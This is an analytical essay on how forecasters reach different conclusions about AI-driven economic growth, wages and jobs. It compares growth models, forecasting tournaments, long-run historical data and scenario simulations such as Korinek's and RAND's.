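Cognitive labour is a third of the economy in Jones and Tonetti's example and half of all inputs in an article by Jones that Conversable Economist describes. If AI made that half free within 15 years, growth would average 4 percent if no displaced workers moved to other work and 9 percent if all of them did. If the share is a third, the range is about 3 to 6 percent. Moll and Imas's baseline is therefore compatible with human-level AI that firms adopt fully within 15 years, as long as physical work stays human. Double-digit growth would need capable robots or a large boost from something the formula omits, such as faster discovery or the extra machines that a richer economy can afford.

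RAND reached a similar figure by simulation. It found that annual growth was higher when autonomous AI could replace workers completely than when AI only assisted people, by a median of 2.6 percentage points and an average of 3.8. If growth with assistive AI stayed near 2 percent, the median difference would imply growth of about 4.6 percent with autonomous AI. RAND assumes that advanced systems are safe and successfully deployed, and treats its result as an upper bound.

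Moll has also bet on his view, putting up $40,000 of the $240,000 staked against MacAskill's side on whether growth will reach 15 percent by 2033. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. It includes only human beings in the population, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

The bet tests for explosive growth and provides little evidence about the baseline. Moll would win if the economy grew by 12 percent every year, which would refute his article, or if AI did nothing for growth.

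### Can the past calibrate a model of AI?

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as an account of past automation but doubts that it can forecast the effects of AI. Jones and Tonetti fit their parameters to decades of data, and Coey argues that AI may change those parameters. AI could help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ.

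Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2. With the private business parameters, raising it only to −1.8 increases Φ from 0.95 to 1.02, which changes the model's prediction from steady growth to an eventual explosion. But the explosion takes about 40 years even when Φ is 2, so Coey's point about φ and λ casts more doubt on the model's long-run predictions than on its forecast for 2040.

Two of Coey's other criticisms are relevant to the near term. One is that each new idea in the model improves machines at all tasks, whereas real firms would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this some formal support. In that paper's model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps rising. Coey also suggests that the original model should include a stock of digital workers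 that investment can expand, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

Jones and Tonetti have answered part of this. Coey's comments of 11 March 2026 addressed a version in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040, and Jones's February slides show only one set of simulations. The 29 March version includes the computer industry's parameters, so it no longer assumes that machines will improve at the economy's past rate. It still doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent recursive self-improvement. Coey admits that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

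Other researchers have built models in which automation is faster and bottlenecks limit growth less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) draws this contrast between Jones and Tonetti's model and the economy-wide feedback loop of Davidson and colleagues. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE still accelerates massively when bottlenecks are much stricter than the default, a σ of about 0.6. But they consider GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. If GATE automates tasks much too quickly, its rapid growth despite bottlenecks is weak evidence about the real economy. The key difference between these models is the pace of automation, and past data can't establish how fast human-level AI would automate tasks.

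### Messy, relational and physical work

Human labour remains a bottleneck only while people still do some essential work. Moll and Imas expect messy jobs, relational goods and scarce physical inputs to limit AI's effect on growth. Human-level AI would affect each of these differently.

Messy jobs are the least secure. By definition, human-level AI can do the cognitive part of them, including what nobody has written down. Firms might be slow to hand over this work, and might keep people to check it, but no longer because it is too hard for AI.

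Relational goods are things that people value because a person provides them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The preference for people could last however much AI improves, and it would slow measured growth if these services took up a rising share of spending. But factories and power stations don't need athletes or kindergarten teachers to expand, so relational goods could hold down GDP growth while the output of everything else grew very rapidly. Slow GDP growth should therefore be little comfort to a government worried about military power or energy use.

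Physical work is the strongest of the three cases in the near term, because human-level AI as defined here doesn't include it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour around the end of the decade, and that AI will then outperform people at every task that growth requires. Human labour would stop being the weak link, so σ would no longer matter much. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast path.

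The evidence for that date is thin. Bayesian Investor relies largely on METR's measurements and other benchmarks of cognitive work, and argues that the trend will extend to physical tasks. Jones treats the two decades spent on self-driving cars as a warning. Driving is only one physical job, and rewiring an old building involves far more variety. Better general-purpose learning could help automate other physical jobs in less than 20 years, but it would have to do so for many jobs at once.

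It is much harder to argue that human bottlenecks will be permanent than that they will be slow to clear. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out what a permanent bottleneck would require. If computing power is limited, people can keep some physical work because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. Such a task is hard to name, because human bodies already do all of them.

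Some physical inputs would still be scarce even then. AI can't create land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist notes, and Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy to constrain growth after 2030. These bottlenecks could keep growth well below the rates in the copying models, but they would not protect wages. Workers share in the gains from automation when labour is the scarce input, but if land or energy is scarce instead, the gains go to its owners.

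## Which starting assumption bears the burden of proof

When past data can't settle what human-level AI would do, forecasters rely on what they believed before they considered AI. The less likely they thought explosive growth was, the stronger the evidence they will demand for it.

### Two attempts to settle the disagreement by debate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, tested whether argument could bring the two sides together. Its tournament ran from June to October and brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. It describes all 80 as AI experts, though they came from several fields.

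For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median was initially 5 percent, and the AI experts' was 25 percent. Participants then read one another's reasons. They could also earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a motive to understand its best arguments. By the end, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent, but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

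Perhaps the participants, who had dozens of questions to answer, had not spent enough time on this one. The institute therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The institute recruited 11 AI sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, who each spent 20 to 80 hours on the study. They had to summarise the other side's key arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

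The second study is only indirect evidence about growth, because its main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Someone could expect explosive growth without a catastrophe, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Even scientists often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Unlike those scholars, forecasters who disagree about the economy of 2100 cannot run new studies together to test their claims about it.

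### Why the same evidence can leave people far apart

The Asterisk essay has no byline, but its author describes himself as a sceptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 debate about explosive growth. That debate, *The Great Inflection?*, was between Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the model of cheap copying discussed above. Clancy took the cautious side, so he appears to be the author.

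Clancy attributes the stalemate to the fact that "our arguments are weak." Jones and Tonetti's economic model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. A reader who already doubted the first set of assumptions has little reason to stop doubting them. Clancy thinks people's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it directly related to AI.

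Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how much starting beliefs matter:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false

A 2.5 percent probability of disruption is the same as odds of 1 to 39. If evidence is four times as likely in a world heading for disruption as in one that isn't, it raises those odds to 4 to 39, or about 9 percent. For someone who starts at 25 percent, or 1 to 3, the same evidence raises the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57 percent.

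| How much likelier the evidence is under disruption | Starting from 2.5% | Starting from 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| 4 times | 9% | 57% | 48 |
| 16 times | 29% | 84% | 55 |
| 100 times | 72% | 97% | 25 |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what the evidence means and still end up further apart in percentage points than they began. A superforecaster at 2.5 percent would need evidence 13 times as likely with disruption as without it to reach the AI experts' starting point of 25 percent. In the second study, a sceptic would have needed evidence about 200 times as likely under the worried group's view as under the sceptic's own to reach that group's 20 percent.

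Starting beliefs don't fully explain the tournament's results, though. Going from 5 to 2.5 percent roughly halves the odds. If the AI experts had interpreted the debate the same way, their median would have fallen from 25 to about 14 percent, but it did not move. Medians can hide individual changes, but the result suggests that the groups also disagreed about what the arguments showed.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's journal paper, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody would soon find out who was right. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. This is reasonable evidence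 of bias among the most worried participants, but it does less to explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people with identical starting beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once they all know one another's conclusions. Lasting disagreement therefore means that people started with different beliefs, reasoned badly or misunderstood one another. The tournament can't show how much each of these causes contributed.

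### Do events confirm what AI believers expected?

Many people who expect disruption see the AI progress of the 2020s as strong evidence for it, because that progress seems to fit a specific model they held long before ChatGPT. They expected computers to approach the power of the human brain, human-level AI to follow, and society then to change abruptly. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing and concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive in the 2020s.

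A prediction made more than 30 years in advance deserves more credit than an explanation fitted afterwards. But people tend to remember the predictions that turned out well. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an earlier prediction, made in 1909 by the historian Henry Adams. Starting from the growth of coal extraction, he predicted that technological progress would become infinitely fast by 2025.

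Moravec's successors made claims about AI and about society, and most of the confirmation so far is for the claims about AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction in which believers think AI is heading from the speed and scale they expect. Rapid progress in AI is strong evidence against anyone who expected the technology to stall. But it should hardly change anyone's odds between disruption and bottlenecks, because it is about equally likely under both baselines, including the one that Moll and Imas use.

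By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, which allowed a small test of both groups' judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and according to the institute's summary, the superforecasters did so more, for example on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about when human-level AI will arrive, but the test did not cover its effect on growth over decades.

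The date of arrival matters a great deal for an overall forecast. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13 percent and the chance of annual world growth above 15 percent by then at 3.75 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests they would put the chance of such growth at roughly 29 percent if they were certain AGI would arrive by 2070. This is only a rough guide, because it combines two medians and some of the AGI in question might arrive just before 2070. These small probabilities are also imprecise, since the same group put the chance of such growth by 2100 at only 2.5 percent, even though that period is 30 years longer.

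Other forecasters are more confident that human-level AI would transform growth. Barnett's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, a question on Metaculus, asks whether world output would grow by at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. The median forecast among 165 forecasters was 57 percent, even though the threshold was twice the growth rate that the superforecasters considered. So forecasters would disagree about the economy even if they all agreed that human-level AI was about to arrive, and much of that disagreement comes from how they read economic history.

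### A century and a half of steady growth

The business-as-usual baseline rests on a long record of steady growth. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports that American GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none permanently raised the growth rate. Jones, who began working for Anthropic after finishing the article, thinks AI might eventually do so.

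*Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) points out that the US growth trend survived two world wars, several crashes and the collapse of the international currency system in 1973. It describes an economy that alternates between fast and slow periods, with growth averaging about 2 percent a year. Only the long-run average has been stable, so a decade of unusually fast growth would not by itself prove that AI had broken the pattern.

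Leading growth economists expect the pattern to last. *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a report on a talk that Besiroglu gave at Stanford in October 2025, describes a survey whose respondents included Jones, Angus Deaton and Robert Gordon. They overwhelmingly expected growth of about 2 percent a year over the coming century, and most gave a 90 percent interval of 1 to 4 percent. Besiroglu noted that economists regard the recent past as the safest guide but acknowledge that leaving out earlier centuries makes a forecast less certain. The interval most of them gave is too narrow to reflect much of that uncertainty.

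Steady growth can't continue forever. Karnofsky observes that the galaxy's atoms or available energy must eventually limit any economy. At 2 percent a year, output would reach 10^70 times today's in a little over 8,000 years, and that multiple is larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. But a limit that far away gives no reason to expect steady growth to end by 2040 or even 2100. Steady growth could also end in a slowdown rather than an acceleration.

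### Growth over thousands of years

Over a longer period, growth has sped up. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that it did so gradually, through the feedback loop between ideas and population that Karnofsky describes. Hanson's eras of foraging, farming and industry instead imply abrupt jumps.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a version of Kremer's idea to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out the random shocks, the model is:

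growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite on a particular date. Roodman's trend line passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, then reaches infinity in 2047. These figures imply a B of about 0.56, which means the growth rate rises by almost half each time the world economy doubles.

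Roodman explains the acceleration with an example. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches four. In the next generation the economy can invest four times as much, which adds four units to each input, raising it from two to six. All four have tripled, so output rises ninefold to 36, compared with fourfold in the previous generation.

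Textbook models avoid this result by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes, so steady growth is built into them. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

The 2026 paper contrasts an "inside view", based on the details of a case, with an "outside view", based on how often similar things have happened before. The inside view is the cautious one here, though people usually expect the outside view to be. On the inside view, world growth should fall to 2.5 percent or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will have less catching up to do. The outside view is Roodman's model of the whole historical record, which implies that a growth explosion is almost inevitable, with a median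 date of 2047.

Roodman interprets his model's infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, and that the world economy may be less stable than it looks. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up to the model, one simulation takes off and then collapses.

The model also fits recent data poorly. Its trend line implies world economic growth of about 8.5 percent a year in 2026, nearly three times the actual rate. Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower than the model predicts from earlier history, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise concludes that growth over the last half-century lagged far behind the long-term trend. An older extrapolation failed completely. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected world population and jokingly announced that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November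 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

Even so, the long record is hard to reconcile with a probability of 2.5 percent. If growth started accelerating again from today's 3 percent, with the same B, it would pass 15 percent in the 2070s. A forecaster who sees a one in ten chance of the old acceleration resuming soon should answer the tournament question with about 10 percent.

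### How reliable are the early data?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough criticism of the case for long-run acceleration. Garfinkel found most of the premodern estimates behind that case extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as an acceleration going back thousands of years.

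A long reply in the comments accepts much of the criticism of the data, noting that growth between the years 1 and 1500 looks faster than before mainly because of the population estimate for the year 1, which could easily be wrong by half. But it argues that growth also sped up gradually after 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with several eras has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit the past more closely even if it is wrong. Roodman's own results give some support to a sudden change, since output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than his model predicted. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration and says he is far from confident.

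Growth must have sped up at some point, and forecasters can know this without good data on ancient Egypt. World output in 2019 was about $9,600 per person in Roodman's units, and bare subsistence is about $400. At 2 percent growth a year, output per person rises from $400 to $9,600 in 160 years. If incomes had grown that fast for much longer, people would once have been too poor to survive.

If growth changes through rare jumps, the starting probability depends on whether forecasters count years or doublings of the economy. Suppose the Industrial Revolution was the only jump since 10,000 BCE. One jump in 12,000 years suggests a chance of about 0.6 percent of another by 2100. But the world economy has doubled only about 15 times in that period, and at 3 percent growth a year it will double three more times by 2100. One jump in 15 doublings suggests a chance of about 20 percent. A single event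 is too little to base a forecast on, but the choice between years and doublings alone produces a larger gap than the one between the superforecasters and the AI experts. Counting doublings makes more sense if larger economies produce more new ideas, and counting years does if jumps depend on rare political or cultural accidents.

### What human-level AI would change

The two histories conflict less than they seem to. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson explains that standard models of innovation are consistent with steady growth since 1880, because extra output had stopped producing extra people. But the same models predict accelerating growth if extra output again produces extra workers, as copying AI systems would allow.

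If Davidson is right, each record is a good guide under different conditions. The steady record is the better default for a forecast that doesn't assume human-level AI. Anyone who predicts 15 percent growth by 2033, for example, has to show that sufficiently capable AI will arrive and spread in time.

Once a forecast assumes human-level AI, the record since 1880 is much weaker evidence, because it comes from an economy that could not manufacture workers. A sceptic then has to explain why cheap artificial workers would not restart the old feedback loop. Slow adoption, physical work and scarce energy are serious answers, but each is a claim about the future that needs its own evidence. The long record can't serve as the default either, because the loop depended on people, who did both physical and mental work and bought what the economy produced. Human-level AI as defined here would replace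 only the mental work.

The burden of proof also depends on the strength of the claim. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect a transformation carry a formidable burden, particularly if they call it inevitable. Giving it a 25 percent chance requires much less. Giving it 2.5 percent is also a strong claim, because it amounts to betting 39 to 1 that growth will stay below 15 percent for the rest of the century. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* also draws only a limited conclusion from the long record. It advises against using Roodman's model to predict when transformative AI will arrive, but considers the model good enough to rebut the claim that such a change would be unprecedented.

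## How the choice of baseline changes forecasts of growth, wages and jobs

Forecasters with different baselines usually also use different models, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the baseline. O'Neill and colleagues plotted five published scenarios for world income per person to 2050 on one chart, including modest growth, an intelligence explosion and human extinction. The chart makes the disagreement easy to see, but each line comes from a study with its own method. A cleaner test keeps one model of the economy and changes only the assumptions about AI.

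### Three scenarios in one model

Korinek and colleagues ran such a test for the years to 2030. In their model, cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of American workers, and AI directly affects only the tasks in these occupations. Electricians, carers and other workers feel its effects indirectly. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year.

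AI's effect on productivity depends on three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, how often people use it for those tasks, and the productivity gain from each use. Multiplying these together, and by labour's 60 percent share of income, gives roughly the rise in total factor productivity. Acemoglu's estimate comes from the same kind of calculation.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of tasks and people used it for those tasks about 10 percent of the time. AI was therefore involved in only 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The figures for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

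| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of the time people use it for them | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per use, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

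A gain of 0.30 makes the work 35 percent more productive, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles its productivity.

The extreme product is 20 times the modest one, and the three assumptions contribute almost equally. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it three times as often, and each use brings 2.7 times the gain. A forecaster who combines the extreme figure for tasks affected with the modest figures for use and gain gets a product of 0.03, little more than half the product in the substantial scenario.

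| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
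| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total income of workers | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income of capital owners | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The effects on GDP are 1.6 and 32.4 percent, about 20 times apart, like the assumptions, so the economic modelling adds little to the spread. But the match is partly a coincidence, because the scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers, which affects GDP too. When a machine takes over a task, firms need more capital, and the extra capital raises output.

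The paper's formulas can separate these effects. If workers could change occupations without delay, the extreme scenario's product would raise GDP by about 24 percent when combined with the modest scenario's figures for replacement and new tasks. Using the extreme figures for replacement and new tasks as well would bring the gain to about 43 percent. Unemployment and slow movement between occupations reduce it to 32.4 percent. Most of the spread comes from the product. More replacement and fewer new tasks add about 19 points, of which the delays and unemployment offset only about 11.

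Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 8 percent a year over the five years to 2030 but reaches 15.4 percent in the final year. At that rate, income per person would double every five years.

### Who gains and who loses by 2030

The choice of scenario hardly changes the forecast of American workers' total income in 2030. In all three scenarios, that income is between 0.5 and 1.4 percent above the no-AI path, while the income of capital owners rises by 3 to 81 percent, depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

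But the scenarios differ greatly in which workers get the money. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' combined pay falls 31 percent below its no-AI path, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Those other workers become scarce relative to everything else, which raises their wages, while former cognitive workers have trouble moving into their occupations. Korinek and colleagues estimate that about one in seven unemployed people who find work normally switch between the two groups. They assume that switching is much harder in the substantial and extreme scenarios because so many people attempt it at once.

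Workers' losses from AI are split between lower wages and higher unemployment, depending on how quickly wages adjust. The same beliefs about AI can therefore lead to a forecast of collapsing office salaries or one of mass unemployment. The main results assume that the cognitive wage closes half the gap to its market level each year. In the extreme scenario, immediate adjustment would put the wage 42 percent below the no-AI path, with only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers unemployed. With very slow adjustment, the wage would end up 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent would be unemployed.

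The average wage depends even more on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If supply rose by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent below the no-AI path. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, the average wage would be 30 percent above that path. They did not measure this response for the AI build-out, but chose a fairly high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and install within a year or two.

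The gains in the extreme scenario are almost three times what cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would keep those workers' income at its no-AI level. Compensating them could be harder in a smaller boom. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's pace with the extreme scenario's rate of replacement and scarce capital. GDP then rises by 7.2 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

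### What the model leaves out

The model contains no advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also leaves out most of the feedback between AI and research. In the model, AI makes the economy larger, and a larger economy spends more on research, but new ideas do not make AI better at automating tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. A forecaster who expects recursive self-improvement has to add it manually as a larger gain per task.

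The model also omits the feedback in which job losses reduce spending and cause more job losses. Its tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so even the extreme scenario has bottlenecks. Someone who starts from the disruption baseline could reasonably object that 15.4 percent is too low a ceiling.

None of the scenarios describes human-level AI in full use. In the extreme one, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks, or about half of cognitive work. If AI instead took over all cognitive work, with the same saving on each task, and every displaced worker eventually moved to another occupation, the same formulas would put GDP at about 2.4 times its no-AI level and the average wage about 16 percent below its own. If investors also supplied any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be about 4.1 times its no-AI level and the average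 wage about 2.4 times.

These figures apply the formulas well outside the range for which Korinek and colleagues chose their numbers, so their exact size means little. The change of sign is more useful because it suggests that human-level AI could raise or lower the average wage even if people still did the physical work, depending on how much new capital was added to employ them.

### Why wages can rise for years and then collapse

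Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* studies the same race between automation and investment over decades. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines gradually learn to do more complex ones. Once machines can do a task, people and machines are interchangeable in it. The wage then depends on two things:

wage ∝ (share of tasks only people can do × output per worker)^(1 ÷ σ)

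Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automation reduces the first term, and investment in machines increases the second. Wages rise as long as output per worker grows faster than the human share of tasks shrinks.

The table gives an example with σ at 0.5. The number of machines doubles at each step, and all figures are multiples of their values today. At the start, machines can do 80 percent of tasks and workers receive 60 percent of income. The last column shows the results if automation stops at 95 percent of tasks while investment continues.

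| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Wage if automation stops at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 4 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 8 | 13 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 16 | 26 | 0.1 | 12 |

In this example, wages double while machines take over three quarters of the work that only people could do at the start, because the remaining human tasks are essential and a growing stock of machines makes each of them more valuable. The wage then drops well below its starting level because the human share falls to a fifth of its previous level in a single step, while output only slightly more than doubles. Once no task needs a person, employers will pay a worker no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, which is about a ninth of today's wage. If the last 5 percent of tasks stays human, final output is only about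 half as large as under full automation, but wages are 12 times today's.

Rising wages are therefore weak evidence against an eventual collapse. In the first three rows, a worker could not tell from wages alone which of the two futures was coming.

The speed of automation also affects wages, because building machines takes time. If machines had only doubled in number by the time they could do 95 percent of tasks, the wage would already be 39 percent below today's. Full automation in five years, as in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, leaves much less time to build machines than full automation in 20.

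In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages keep rising because there are always enough complex tasks that machines can't yet do, so automation never outruns investment for long. Their baseline AGI scenario instead assumes that the complexity of tasks people can do has a limit and that machines reach it within 20 years, which causes wages to collapse. The forecasts differ because of this assumption about the hardest human tasks, on which past economic data provide very little evidence.

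Two additions to the model can change what happens after full automation. If machines also speed up technological progress, every input to production, including labour, can earn more. If land or some other fixed resource becomes scarce, wages fall further.

### A world of tools and a world of agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, also isolated the effect of the baseline by running the same economy twice in the RAND simulation mentioned earlier, once with AI that can only assist people and once with AI that can replace them. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive but can't work alone. In "Agent World", autonomous systems can do any job, including research, and firms can create more of them by buying computing power. Each agent does the production work of one to ten people.

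Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. Tool World and Agent World begin with the same output, capital, population and technology. Growth averages 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, so letting AI replace people adds 3.8 percentage points a year compared with Tool World.

By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average 3.55 times Tool World's. The average growth gap of 3.8 points a year would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, but a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average GDP ratio. At the median gap of 2.6 points, Agent World's GDP would be about 1.7 times as large, which better describes what typically happens in the model.

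Agent World's faster growth follows almost directly from how Sytsma defines the scenario. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising because the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The size of the gap depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, and the report's highest value for this is 1,000 times its lowest. In about 2 percent of runs, agents are so inefficient and computing power so scarce that Tool World grows slightly faster.

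Replacing only some human researchers with agents raises growth much less than replacing all of them. Annual growth in Agent World pulls ahead by more than 15 percentage points by 2045 in runs where agents make up over 90 percent of the research workforce, but an agent share of 10 to 50 percent adds little. Weak-link models show a similar pattern, since most of their gain comes from automating the last tasks, but the cause is different in Sytsma's model, which treats agents and people as perfect substitutes. There, ideas get harder to find, and only a very large number of agents can make up for that.

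Sytsma's model can't show how the gains would be divided between workers and owners. It assigns a fixed 35 percent of income to ordinary capital and counts AI agents as labour, so income that went to the agents' owners would appear as labour income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare how income is divided in similar cases. If AI remains a tool that people need to operate, human work keeps a stable share of income. If AI can do every essential task, the scarce input becomes the computers and robots it runs on, and their share of income rises towards 100 percent.

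Most people own very little of that kind of capital. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution but above 0.9 for ownership of public stock. If ownership stayed as it is, Agent World's higher growth would reach most households only through taxes and transfers.

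### What experts expect if AI advances rapidly

The models show what follows from each assumption, but not which assumptions are plausible. Karger and colleagues asked people for their own forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. They forecast the economy first without conditions, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

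The rapid condition is close to human-level AI and exceeds it in some ways. In it, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The condition describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it.

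| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecast under rapid progress as growth of around 4 percent. So even people who accept the most disruptive premise about AI mostly expect growth like that of the 1950s and 1960s. American growth averaged 4.06 percent from 1951 to 1973, though the population was also growing faster then.

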